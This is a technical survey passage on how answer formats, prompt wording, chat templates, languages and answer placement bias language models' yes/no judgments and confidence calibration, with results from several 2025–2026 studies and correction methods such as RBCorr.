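Models differ in whether they favour "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes/no questions about simple inferences, with reasoning turned off or reduced where possible. For example, a model might be told that somebody must be at a party and asked whether that person will probably be there. They measured bias as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on questions whose correct answer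 is "no". It ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, which answered "yes" to almost every question, to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Among the stronger models, it was +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Some of the "no" bias comes from a debatable answer key. Suppose the prompt states only that somebody *might* be at the party. It doesn't follow that they will probably be there, so "no" is correct when the question is whether it is true that they probably will. When the question is whether it is *false* that they probably will, the key's answer is "yes". But the prompt doesn't establish that either, so a careful reasoner could answer "no" to both questions. Opus 4.7 agreed with the key on only 25% of the negated questions about invalid inferences. On valid inferences, which don't have this problem, its bias reverses to +0.13.

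The models still differ under this restriction. On valid inferences, Qwen3 8B has a bias of +0.52 and Qwen3 14B has a bias of −0.34, although they belong to the same family and differ mainly in size. An evaluator therefore can't infer a model's bias from others in its family.

The wording of a negation also affects how often models say "yes". Hasan and colleagues compared questions of the form "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", which should have the same answer. Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 24% of the first kind and 85% of the second, and Opus 4.7 said "yes" to 10% and 66%. In everyday English, the second form often invites agreement, like "Isn't it correct that...?", so "yes" is not always a mistake. A test that pairs a claim with its denial has to avoid such phrasings, or it will measure how the model interprets an ambiguous question.

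### Swapping the letters on factual questions

In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) measured how the answer format affects a model's probabilities on factual material. The paper is mainly about checking calibration when those probabilities are hidden, but they first had to find out whether the letters in their prompt affected the scores. They used BoolQ, which contains naturally occurring yes/no questions, and statements made by pairing each MMLU question with one of its candidate answers. The prompt asks whether the statement is true or false and offers "A. True" and "B. False" or, in the swapped version, "A. False" and "B. True".

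If the letters made no difference, the probability of "true" would stay the same. The average change, ignoring its direction, was:

| Model | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 points |

A change of 23 points can turn a 60% "true" into a 63% "false". The 2022 test by Kadavath and colleagues always put "True" at option (A), so it could not have detected this kind of effect. However, the four models here are small and no longer recent, and the table doesn't show how large the effect is in current ones. It also doesn't separate the effect of the letter from that of its position, because A was at the top in both versions and the models may have favoured the first line. The average ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the models consistently preferred one letter or shifted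 in different directions for different statements.

### How a word bias changes confidence

A simple model shows what a steady preference would do. Suppose that the log-odds of "True" are the sum of two parts:

log-odds of "True" = evidence + word bias.

The evidence term is positive when the model's knowledge favours the claim and negative when it counts against the claim, while the word bias is the same for every claim. Lu and colleagues fitted an equation of this type to the headline answers and estimated a term of −1.32 for the word "Yes", with a wide interval from −2.16 to −0.47. Such an equation also explains why Huang's biases were largest on undecided questions, since a fixed shift in log-odds changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1.

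If a true claim has evidence of +1.5, its denial is false and has evidence of −1.5. With a word bias of −0.8, the log-odds are +0.7 for the claim and −2.3 for the denial, so P(True) is 0.67 and 0.09 respectively. The table adds two more true claims, one with weak evidence and one for which the model's knowledge is misleading.

| Claim | Evidence | P(True) without bias | P(True) with bias | Verdict with bias | Confidence in the verdict |
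|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | +1.5 | 0.82 | 0.67 | "true" (right) | 0.67 |
| Its denial | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | "false" (right) | 0.91 |
| True claim, weak evidence | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.43 | "false" (wrong) | 0.57 |
| True claim, misleading evidence | −0.7 | 0.33 | 0.18 | "false" (wrong) | 0.82 |

The probabilities of the claim and its denial add up to 0.76 when they should add up to 1. The bias is a level shift, so it doesn't change the order of the four claims by P(True) and doesn't matter if someone only wants to sort claims from most to least likely.

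The bias misleads anyone who compares confidence in "true" verdicts with confidence in "false" ones. The model has equally strong evidence about the claim and its denial, and both verdicts are right, but it has 0.67 confidence in the "true" and 0.91 in the "false". Without the bias, both would be 0.82. In the last row, a wrong "false" has 0.82 confidence, more than the 0.67 for the right "true" in the first row. Without the bias, the right verdict would have 0.82 and the wrong one 0.67. A newsroom that published every verdict with at least 80% confidence would therefore publish the mistake and hold back the correct answer. The bias also changes verdicts when the evidence is weak, as in the third row.

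Asking each question twice, with the meanings of the letters swapped, cancels a constant bias. If the model favours the letter A, its log-odds for "True" are evidence plus bias when A means True, and evidence minus bias when A means False, so the average of the two is the evidence. Plaud and colleagues instead chose one of the two versions at random for each question, to keep a preference for A from favouring "true" over the whole dataset. But this raises the scores of some claims and lowers those of others, so a bias that would have shifted every score equally changes the order of the claims instead. Another way to remove the bias is to ask about a claim and its denial, then subtract the second log-odds from the first. Methods that compare a claim with rival claims remove it in the same way.

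### Claims and their denials in practice

The bias cancels only if it is constant, and comparing the model's answers to a claim and its denial can test this. With a constant bias of −0.8, the two log-odds always add up to −1.6. The two probabilities would add up to 0.62 for a claim with no evidence either way, 0.76 at evidence of 1.5 and 0.97 at evidence of 4, so their sum should be close to 1 when the model is sure.

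Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran such a test on 160 items. In 100, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 are medical research questions whose answer is affirmative, negative or inconclusive. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, and the prompt says so. For each label, the researchers asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", for a total of 480 pairs. They chose this wording because "Is the label not X?" can sound leading.

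They tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. They read the probability it gave to "yes" as the first word of its answer, and they asked it to write probabilities for "yes" and "no". They also tested Jev, a specialised model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. The mean gap is the average distance between the sum of the two probabilities and 1.

| Probability | Mean gap | Mean sum | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
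|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |

Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its denial in 41% of pairs. The two probabilities summed to 0.74 on average, close to the 0.76 in the invented example, but a constant bias does not explain the details. The gap between the sum and 1 hardly depended on how sure the model was of the first statement, at 0.30 for the least confident answers and 0.27 for the most confident. Measured in log-odds, it was largest for the most confident answers. The gap also varied greatly by label, from 0.48 for "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second) down to about 0.11 for "contradiction" and "negative", the two labels that express falsity. For "entailment", Qwen's probabilities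 averaged 0.11 for the statement and only 0.42 for its denial.

The word "not" was not the main cause of Qwen's bias towards "no" either. The researchers also asked whether the label was "either X or Y". With three possible labels, this means the same as "not Z". These statements are true two times in three, but Qwen gave them an average probability of 0.43, and gave the versions with "not" 0.50. The bias therefore varied with the statement, and subtracting a single number would not remove it.

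Qwen's stated probabilities erred in the opposite direction, with more pairs getting "yes" to both than "no" to both. The same model looks too reluctant or too willing to accept statements, depending on how one measures its confidence. The stated probabilities were also coarse, with 70% of them either 0.95 or 0.05. The two probabilities in a pair summed to more than 0.1 away from 1 in only 12% of pairs, against 19% for Jev, but the errors in those pairs were large.

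Jev's gap was about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce, so Jev is not fully consistent. The gap shrank with confidence, from 0.142 for its least certain answers to 0.018 for its most certain. A constant bias would produce roughly this pattern, but it would not make the gap in log-odds shrink, as it also did. Most of the error came from accepting single labels too readily. When asked about the three labels separately, Jev gave them probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average.

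Jev was more consistent than Qwen's token probabilities even when the two were similarly confident. High confidence can itself shrink the gap, since two probabilities near 0 and 1 leave little room for one, so Li and colleagues compared the 253 pairs in which both methods gave similar values to the first statement. The gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's token probabilities. A more serious limit is that they used a single wording for each kind of question. Jev's answers to "not X" and to "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its whole gap, so some of its apparent trouble with denial may be sensitivity to any change of wording.

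A model can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a model that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would have a gap of zero. In this test, Jev was more consistent and also somewhat more accurate. The label it rated most probable matched the reference in 64% of items, compared with 56% for Qwen's token probabilities.

Some tests can make a model look consistent just because it often answers "no". Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, asked four small models whether a conclusion follows from some premises and whether its denial does. They counted a contradiction only when the two probabilities added up to more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B had almost no contradictions by this measure, but it gave a definite verdict on only 7% of the examples. Answering "no" to both questions can be correct here, because the premises may not settle whether the conclusion is true,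 but it can't be correct in Li and colleagues' test, where each label either applies or doesn't.

### Subtracting the bias

When the format is fixed, one can estimate a model's average bias and subtract it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested this on 12 open base and instruction-tuned models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. All of them leaned moderately towards "No" on yes/no questions. Larger models usually leaned less than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models less than base models.

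The correction needs a small calibration set of questions with known answers, half of them "yes" and half "no". Evaluators average the log probability the model gives to each answer word over this set, then subtract each word's average from its log probability on every other question. The word with the higher corrected score becomes the answer. In the example above, the true claim and its denial have log-odds of +0.7 and −2.3. Their average is −0.8, which equals the bias, and subtracting it restores the log-odds to +1.5 and −1.5.

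The correction depends on the balance of true and false claims in the calibration set. If 80% of the claims were true, each with evidence of +1.5, and the rest were false with −1.5, the average log-odds would be +0.1. Subtracting that would slightly worsen the bias, from −0.8 to −0.9. Even with a balanced set, the correction can be wrong if a model recognises false claims more easily than true ones. With evidence of +1.5 for true claims and −3 for false ones, an unbiased model would have an average of −0.75, and subtracting that would bias it towards "true".

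In practice it worked well on yes/no questions. Bhatt and Ivanova found that 100 calibration questions were generally enough, and with that number the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B changed as follows:

| Test | Base model, before → after | Instruction-tuned, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Short reading comprehension (bAbI) | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| Arithmetic | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
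| Properties of things (COMPS) | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

Before correction, the base model gave the same word as its answer to 91% of the questions on the reading test. After correction, it was about as accurate as the instruction-tuned version on three of the four tests, so much of the apparent difference between the two models came from bias rather than knowledge. Correction changed accuracy by less than one point on four-option MMLU questions, where the models had little bias to begin with.

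An older method, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by giving the model an empty question such as "N/A" and checking which answer it favours. On the reading test, this raised the base model's score by only 11.8 points, compared with 28.9 for RBCorr. The model's bias on an empty question evidently did not predict its bias on real ones well. Estimating the bias by averaging over real questions, without knowing their correct answers, raised the score by 26.5 points, nearly as much as RBCorr.

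These gains are in accuracy, and Bhatt and Ivanova did not measure whether the corrected probabilities were well calibrated. The correction shifts the log-odds of every claim by the same amount, so it cannot improve the ranking of claims by P(True). It moves the threshold between "false" and "true", and makes confidence in the two verdicts more comparable if the bias is close to constant.

A correction seldom works outside the setting it comes from. The researchers took the averages from one dataset, model or prompt format and applied them to another. They called a transfer successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10% of those between models and between prompt formats. This criterion is strict, especially where the original gain was small, but the average results were also poor. Accuracy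 rose by 1.3 points in transfers between datasets and did not rise in those between models or prompt formats. Someone who changes the instruction at the top of a prompt therefore needs a new set of questions with known answers. The correction isn't available in this form for models whose token probabilities are hidden.

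## The same answer under different prompts and spellings

Changing a model's prompt often changes its answer too, which makes a change in its confidence hard to interpret. Kim and Kang therefore held the answer fixed. They took open-ended questions from TriviaQA, the science set SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, and put them to five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 answers. Every answer kept its right-or-wrong label and the confidence the model had stated for it. The researchers changed only the text in front of the answer, then measured the answer's token confidence. For example, if a model had answered "Canberra", they put that word after three different prompts and computed its probability each time.

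### One answer in three places

| Place | Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The question and "Answer:", both in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| After "Answer:" | The question in the user's turn, "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| After "Guess:" | The confidence prompt in the user's turn, "Guess:" at the start of the assistant's | 0.732 | 0.757 |

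The confidence prompt comes from Tian and colleagues. It instructs the model to give only its best guess, as short as possible, and the probability that the guess is right, from 0.0 to 1.0. The models had produced all their answers under this prompt.

Mean token confidence was almost five times as high after "Guess:" as after the bare question. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after "Guess:". ECE typically changed by 0.287 within a single combination, but increases and decreases offset each other, so the average was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after "Guess:". High confidence is better calibrated when a model is usually right, and when accuracy was below 0.5, token confidence was never better calibrated after "Guess:".

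The rise in AUROC shows that the order of the confidence scores changed, since shifting them all equally would have left it at 0.568. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations. Rescaling didn't remove the difference between the prompts either. With Platt scaling fitted separately to each, the Brier score was still 0.200 after the bare question and 0.170 after "Guess:". Scaling fitted under one prompt always did worse under the other than scaling fitted there, so a cutoff chosen under one prompt may not suit another.

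A likely reason is that token confidence after a bare question depends both on how likely the model is to reply with a bare name and on which name it would give. Assistants often begin with a full sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is", which leaves little probability for "Canberra" as the first word. Suppose a model, when it replies with a bare name, gives a right answer to one question with probability 0.9 and a wrong answer to another with probability 0.5. If it replies that way 10% of the time to the first question and 40% of the time to the second, the token confidences are 0.09 and 0.20, so the wrong answer ranks higher. An instruction to give only a name would bring the confidences close to 0.9 and 0.5, and the right answer would rank higher.

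### Which part of the prompt matters

Another experiment by Kim and Kang fits this explanation, though they did not test it directly. They added to the confidence prompt one piece at a time and scored the same answers after each version, with either "Answer:" or "Guess:" at the start of the assistant's turn.

| Prompt in the user's turn | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean, "Answer:" | Mean, "Guess:" |
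|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

The instruction to give only a short guess, which doesn't mention confidence, produces the biggest jump. Moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's lowered AUROC only from 0.568 to 0.549. The effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the prompt. After "Guess:", asking for a probability raised the mean by 0.07 and left AUROC almost unchanged, so on average it acted like a level shift. After "Answer:", the same request lowered AUROC by 0.033 and hardly moved the mean.

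Confidence after "Guess:" is high partly because the models generated the original answers after that prompt, picking the most probable token at each step, so those answers were bound to score well there. The researchers also collected a second set of answers under the short-guess instruction. The original answers scored 0.187 higher than the second set after "Guess:", but the two differed by only 0.008 after the bare question. The improvement in ranking does not depend on this selection. The second set was not generated after "Guess:", yet its AUROC rose from 0.573 after the bare question to 0.730 after "Guess:". Its AUROC was highest, at 0.775, under the short-guess instruction that produced it.

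These differences are large enough to change whether token confidence or stated confidence looks better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than that of token confidence after the bare question but lower than that of token confidence after "Guess:". The effect was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in the base versions of the five models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. However, some of these base models failed to follow the requested format so often that few of their answers were usable.

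### Multiple choice

A true/false question permits only two answers, so it resembles a multiple-choice question more than an open one. Kim and Kang repeated the comparison on SciQ and MMLU with four lettered options. One prompt asked for the letter alone and the other for the letter and a probability. Between the two prompts, AUROC changed by 0.043 on average and ECE by 0.071, compared with 0.189 and 0.287 for open questions. Most of the change in AUROC came from Qwen3.5 9B, whose AUROC changed by 0.173 on SciQ and 0.122 on MMLU. For the other four models, the change averaged 0.016.

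Those figures overstate the protection that multiple choice gives, because both multiple-choice prompts included an instruction to write only a letter. The closest comparison on open questions is between the short-guess instruction and the full confidence prompt, where AUROC differed by 0.050 and ECE by 0.113. The letter-only instruction therefore accounts for much of the apparent advantage of multiple choice. A true/false prompt that requires a one-word answer should avoid most of this problem, though the result for Qwen3.5 9B is a reason to check each model.

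Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for anyone who reports confidence scores. It asks for:

- the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer
- confirmation that the score and the correctness label both refer to that answer
- the full prompt under which the researchers read the token confidence, including the chat template and the point where the answer starts
- the way they combined token probabilities
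- the rule for marking an answer correct, and the answer format
- AUROC as well as ECE, with the binning method and confidence intervals
- the source and exact wording of any answer they supplied to the model.

After the bare question, the prompt had the largest effect of these choices, changing the gap in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287. Requiring an exact match with the answer key instead of a loose one changed the gap by 0.181, using only the first token by 0.054, and estimating ECE differently by at most 0.027. The researchers found a full description of the prompt for only 11 of the 15 methods used in twelve earlier comparisons of the two kinds of confidence.

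### Supplying the answer

Stated confidence also depends on the written form of the answer. Kim and Kang began the assistant's reply with "Guess:", an answer they had chosen, and "Probability:", then let the model write the number. They did not tell the model where the answer came from. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, so they could compare the reference form with the first alternative on the list. They also supplied wrong answers that another model had given to the same question.

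| Comparison | Difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Reference form minus another correct form | +0.114 |
| The same, only where the two forms differ | +0.152 |
| Reference form minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| The same, only for wrong options listed by the question set | +0.083 |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Reference form minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |

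The form of a right answer affected the models' confidence about twice as much as whether the answer was right. The models gave the right answer and the plausible wrong one the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and gave the wrong one more in 22%. On TriviaQA alone, right answers in their reference form scored 0.074 higher than wrong ones, but right answers in the alternative form scored 0.019 lower. The effect of form ranged from 0.030 for Llama 3 8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5 9B.

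The comparison with wrong answers is a hard test because it uses questions that another model got wrong. The tested models were right on only 23.6% of these, so the small margin partly reflects missing knowledge. When the researchers instead supplied the answer to a different question, mean confidence dropped to 0.183. Models can clearly reject an answer of the wrong kind, although those questions were also easier. Fact-checking requires the harder task of distinguishing the right answer from another plausible one.

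### Whether an unusual spelling is evidence

The spelling result could also reflect a sensible inference. If people and models usually write correct answers in a standard form, an unusual form is weak evidence that the writer doesn't know the subject, and somebody unsure of the answer could reasonably lower their confidence. Kim and Kang's counts give this some support. When the models' own answers were right, they matched the reference form 77% of the time and the alternative 18%.

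A drop from 0.80 to 0.65, about the size of the 0.152 in the table, takes the odds from 4:1 to about 1.9:1, a likelihood ratio of 0.46. By Bayes' rule, the unusual form would have to be about twice as common among wrong answers as among right ones to justify that drop. The 77% and 18% describe only right answers, so they can't show whether it is. The argument also applies only when the model is uncertain whether the answer is right. If the model has learned the answer and recognises both forms as the same person or place, the spelling adds no evidence. The spelling also carries no evidence when an editor rewrites every claim in a house style.

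Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran a test with less of this ambiguity. They altered true and false statements in the same ways, so an alteration gave no evidence of whether a statement was true. They added typos and stray punctuation, inverted the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, machine-translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated statements, which reverses the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B then judged each statement in a P(True) prompt with six solved examples. Its AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original statements and fell as the altered text became less familiar. The researchers measured familiarity by perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability.

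If the model had only become more cautious about odd spelling, its confidence would have shifted equally for true and false statements, leaving AUROC within each altered set unchanged. The model therefore lost some of its ability to tell true from false. Some of that loss is reasonable, since enough typos would confuse a human reader too, and machine translation introduces mistakes. Haller and colleagues tested ten models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and saw no sign that size solved the problem.

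### Rewording the request

Most rewordings have much smaller effects than the change from a bare question to a full confidence prompt. Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on 11 models, from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters plus GPT-4o, with 1,000 questions from each of four sets. To measure robustness, they worded the request for an answer in ten ways, kept the cases where the model gave an equivalent answer, and subtracted the average standard deviation of its confidence from 1. A robustness of 0.95 means confidence typically varied by about 0.05. They measured stability the same way, across equivalent answers that the model gave to one prompt. Sensitivity is how much further apart confidence scores are for different answers than for equivalent ones. The ranges below cover the four question sets.

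| Confidence | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |

Stated confidence looks best on the first two measures partly because it hardly changes. P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.347 when two answers differed in both meaning and correctness, compared with 0.231 when both were right or both were wrong. For stated confidence, the figures were 0.089 and 0.084. It also differed little between right and plausible wrong answers in the supplied-answer test.

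The finding that token confidence is highly robust seems to contradict Kim and Kang, but all ten of Xia and colleagues' prompts asked for a short answer or one without explanation, so the most important part of the prompt did not change. The stability figures also come from spellings the model chose itself, which are less likely to be unusual than alternatives from a list.

Some individual cases are more extreme than the averages suggest. Qwen2.5 14B correctly answered "the anode" to a chemistry question under all ten prompts, but its P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The same model's P(True) behaved as one would hope when it was asked for the capital of the ancient Chinese state of Cao Wei. P(True) was 1.00 for its answer "Luoyang" in both Latin and Chinese script, and 0.00 for a different answer. The token confidences were 0.47 and 0.61 for the two spellings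 and 0.46 for the different answer.

Rewording the request for confidence changes stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer does. Xia and colleagues tried seven versions of the confidence request, which asked for a "probability", "confidence" or "certainty", used different scales, or offered a list of phrases. The robustness of stated confidence was 0.913 across these versions and 0.986 across the ten answer prompts. Some of the variation across the seven versions must come from converting phrases into numbers.

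The changes were also modest on average in more recent models. Meyer and colleagues kept 99 trivia answers each from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and used two new prompts to ask again how likely each answer was to be correct. One paraphrased the original request. The other asked for the probability that the answer was *incorrect*, which the researchers subtracted from 1.

| Model | New prompt | Mean change | Answers crossing 0.8 | AUROC, before → after |
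|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 0.920 → 0.944 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of error | 0.043 | 4.0% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% | 0.959 → 0.927 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of error | 0.066 | 6.1% | 0.959 → 0.909 |

Between four and nine of the 99 answers crossed the cutoff each time. The AUROC changes are weak evidence because each model made so few errors. Sonnet's replies also involve some randomness that the researchers could not turn off, so part of its variation might have appeared even with an unchanged prompt.

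Phalod found that changing the prompt changed how a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, ranked the same answers to TruthfulQA questions. The AUROC of its P(True) was 0.548 under a plain True/False prompt and 0.620 under one that presented the task as an audit.

### Changing the language

An English-speaking company might use an English prompt to check a French answer to a Hindi question. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* varies the languages of the question, answer and prompt separately. It tests ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The three sets of 960 questions were translated trivia, translated multiple-choice questions, and questions about the culture of each language's speakers. Each model judged each of its answers six times, once with the prompt in each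 language. The words "True" and "False" stayed in English because many models split the translated words into several tokens.

On average, the language of the checking instruction had little effect, changing AUROC by at most 0.02 and ECE by at most 0.04, in a test where ECE was already between 0.27 and 0.37. Asking for the answer in the same language as the question or the instruction improved AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 on the trivia and cultural questions, but had no clear effect on the multiple-choice ones. Small changes in ECE can still change how models rank. Llama 3.2 3B fell from second place to ninth when the researchers changed only the language of the instruction, from English to the other five.

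A model's confidence in a single answer could change completely with the language of the instruction. One model, asked in English when the Great Fire of London took place, answered correctly in French that it lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. The model gave this answer a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, 0.18 in Korean, 0.03 in Japanese and practically zero in Chinese or Hindi. The researchers picked this example because it had the widest range among 109 answers that people had checked, so it isn't typical.

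Changing the chat template had a far larger effect than any change of language. Qwen3 8B has a template for a "thinking" mode, in which the model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers read P(True) under that template without letting the model reason first, so "True" and "False" were probably both unlikely next words. On the same cultural answers as before, 50% of which were correct, AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.572, meaning P(True) could barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Yet ECE improved from 0.236 to 0.143, because the median P(True) dropped from 1.00 to 0.52, close to the model's accuracy. A comparison based only on ECE would therefore have favored the thinking template.

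## Whether the model or the user gave the answer

Text in the assistant's turn normally comes from the model, so moving an answer there from the user's turn makes the answer look like the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this changes the confidence of six open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B. They first measured how much of chat models' poor calibration comes from the template.

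### Training and the template

They gave MMLU questions to each base model, to the instruction-tuned version with the same plain prompt, and to the instruction-tuned version inside its chat template. They read confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. ECE rose at both steps:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
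| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Average of all six | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, training accounts for 0.131 of the increase and the template for 0.027, about a sixth of the total. The split varies a lot between models. The template contributed nearly as much as the training for Llama 3.1 8B and almost nothing for Qwen3 4B. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with training and by another 1.1 with the template, so the tuned models had not lost knowledge. Some of the template's share may come from wording, because the researchers rephrased the instruction when they added the template.

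*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why training has this effect. If a base model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of its training text, so training should remove the mismatch. Training that rewards the replies people prefer creates no such pressure. Consistent with this, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned only on example replies was better calibrated than one that also had preference training. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can also worsen calibration, but that label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, reduces the error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem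 partly to developers, who seldom measure calibration and so don't optimise for it.

### The same answer in two turns

In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn. In the assistant version, the user asks the question, the assistant answers with one of the four options, and the user then asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the user version, a single user message contains the question, the options, the answer and the request for confidence. The researchers asked for confidence with a P(True) prompt, as a percentage and as a verbal rating. The table gives the mean confidence when the answer is in the assistant's turn minus the mean when it is in the user's turn.

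| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.081 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.195 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.070 | 0.354 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.312 | 0.121 | 0.273 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.158 | 0.321 | 0.198 |
| **Average** | **0.158** | **0.181** | **0.268** |

Every difference is positive, but individual models vary widely around the averages. Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence hardly changed, although its P(True) rose by 0.110. Qwen3 30B had the smallest difference of the six models in P(True) and the largest in both kinds of stated confidence. So a model that shows little effect when asked one way may still show a large effect when asked another way. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, a commercial model, and found differences of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222.

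The researchers tried every option for each question, so the model rated one right answer and three wrong ones, and it would have picked at most one of the four itself. The experiment therefore shows how a model treats an answer that somebody has placed in its turn, which may differ from how it treats an answer it has produced.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an "ownership bias". They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. This inference has some basis in ordinary use, since the options Llama 3.1 8B chooses on these questions are correct 69% of the time, compared with 25% for options picked at random. But the model can already work out from the question which option it would choose, so whether an answer appears in the user's turn or the model's should add little information. In this experiment it added none, because every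 option appeared in both turns.

Besides the apparent author, the two prompts also differ in wording ("your answer" or "the answer") and layout (a conversation or a single message). A cleaner control would keep the layout and change only the attribution, as *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) does by telling a model that the earlier answer came from another model. The word "your" is probably not the main cause. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions. Saying who wrote something made little difference, but putting it in the assistant's turn often made a large one. The answer itself can matter too. In Kim and Kang's supplied-answer test, with everything in the assistant's turn, the models were slightly more confident in their own wrong answers than in another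 model's.

Confidence was still higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn after Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues removed the options from the MMLU questions and showed a single answer. The difference was 0.075 for P(True), 0.165 for percentages and 0.196 for verbal ratings. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average differences were 0.195, 0.101 and 0.135, respectively, though Qwen3 30B's stated confidence differed by only about 0.01 on these problems.

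### Presenting the answer as the user's

These results suggest a simple remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask there how likely the answer is to be correct. The table shows the average ECE over the six models on the multiple-choice questions, again with every option rated in turn.

| Confidence | Base model | Instruction-tuned, no template | Assistant's turn | User's turn |
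|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal rating | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer to the user's turn closed about half of the calibration gap between chat and base models for P(True), and most of it for percentages. For verbal ratings, the chat models ended up better calibrated than the base models. That is a large gain for a change of prompt, but the starting point was very poor. The confidences for the four options should add up to 100%, but they totaled roughly 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and still 135% to 243% when it was in the user's turn.

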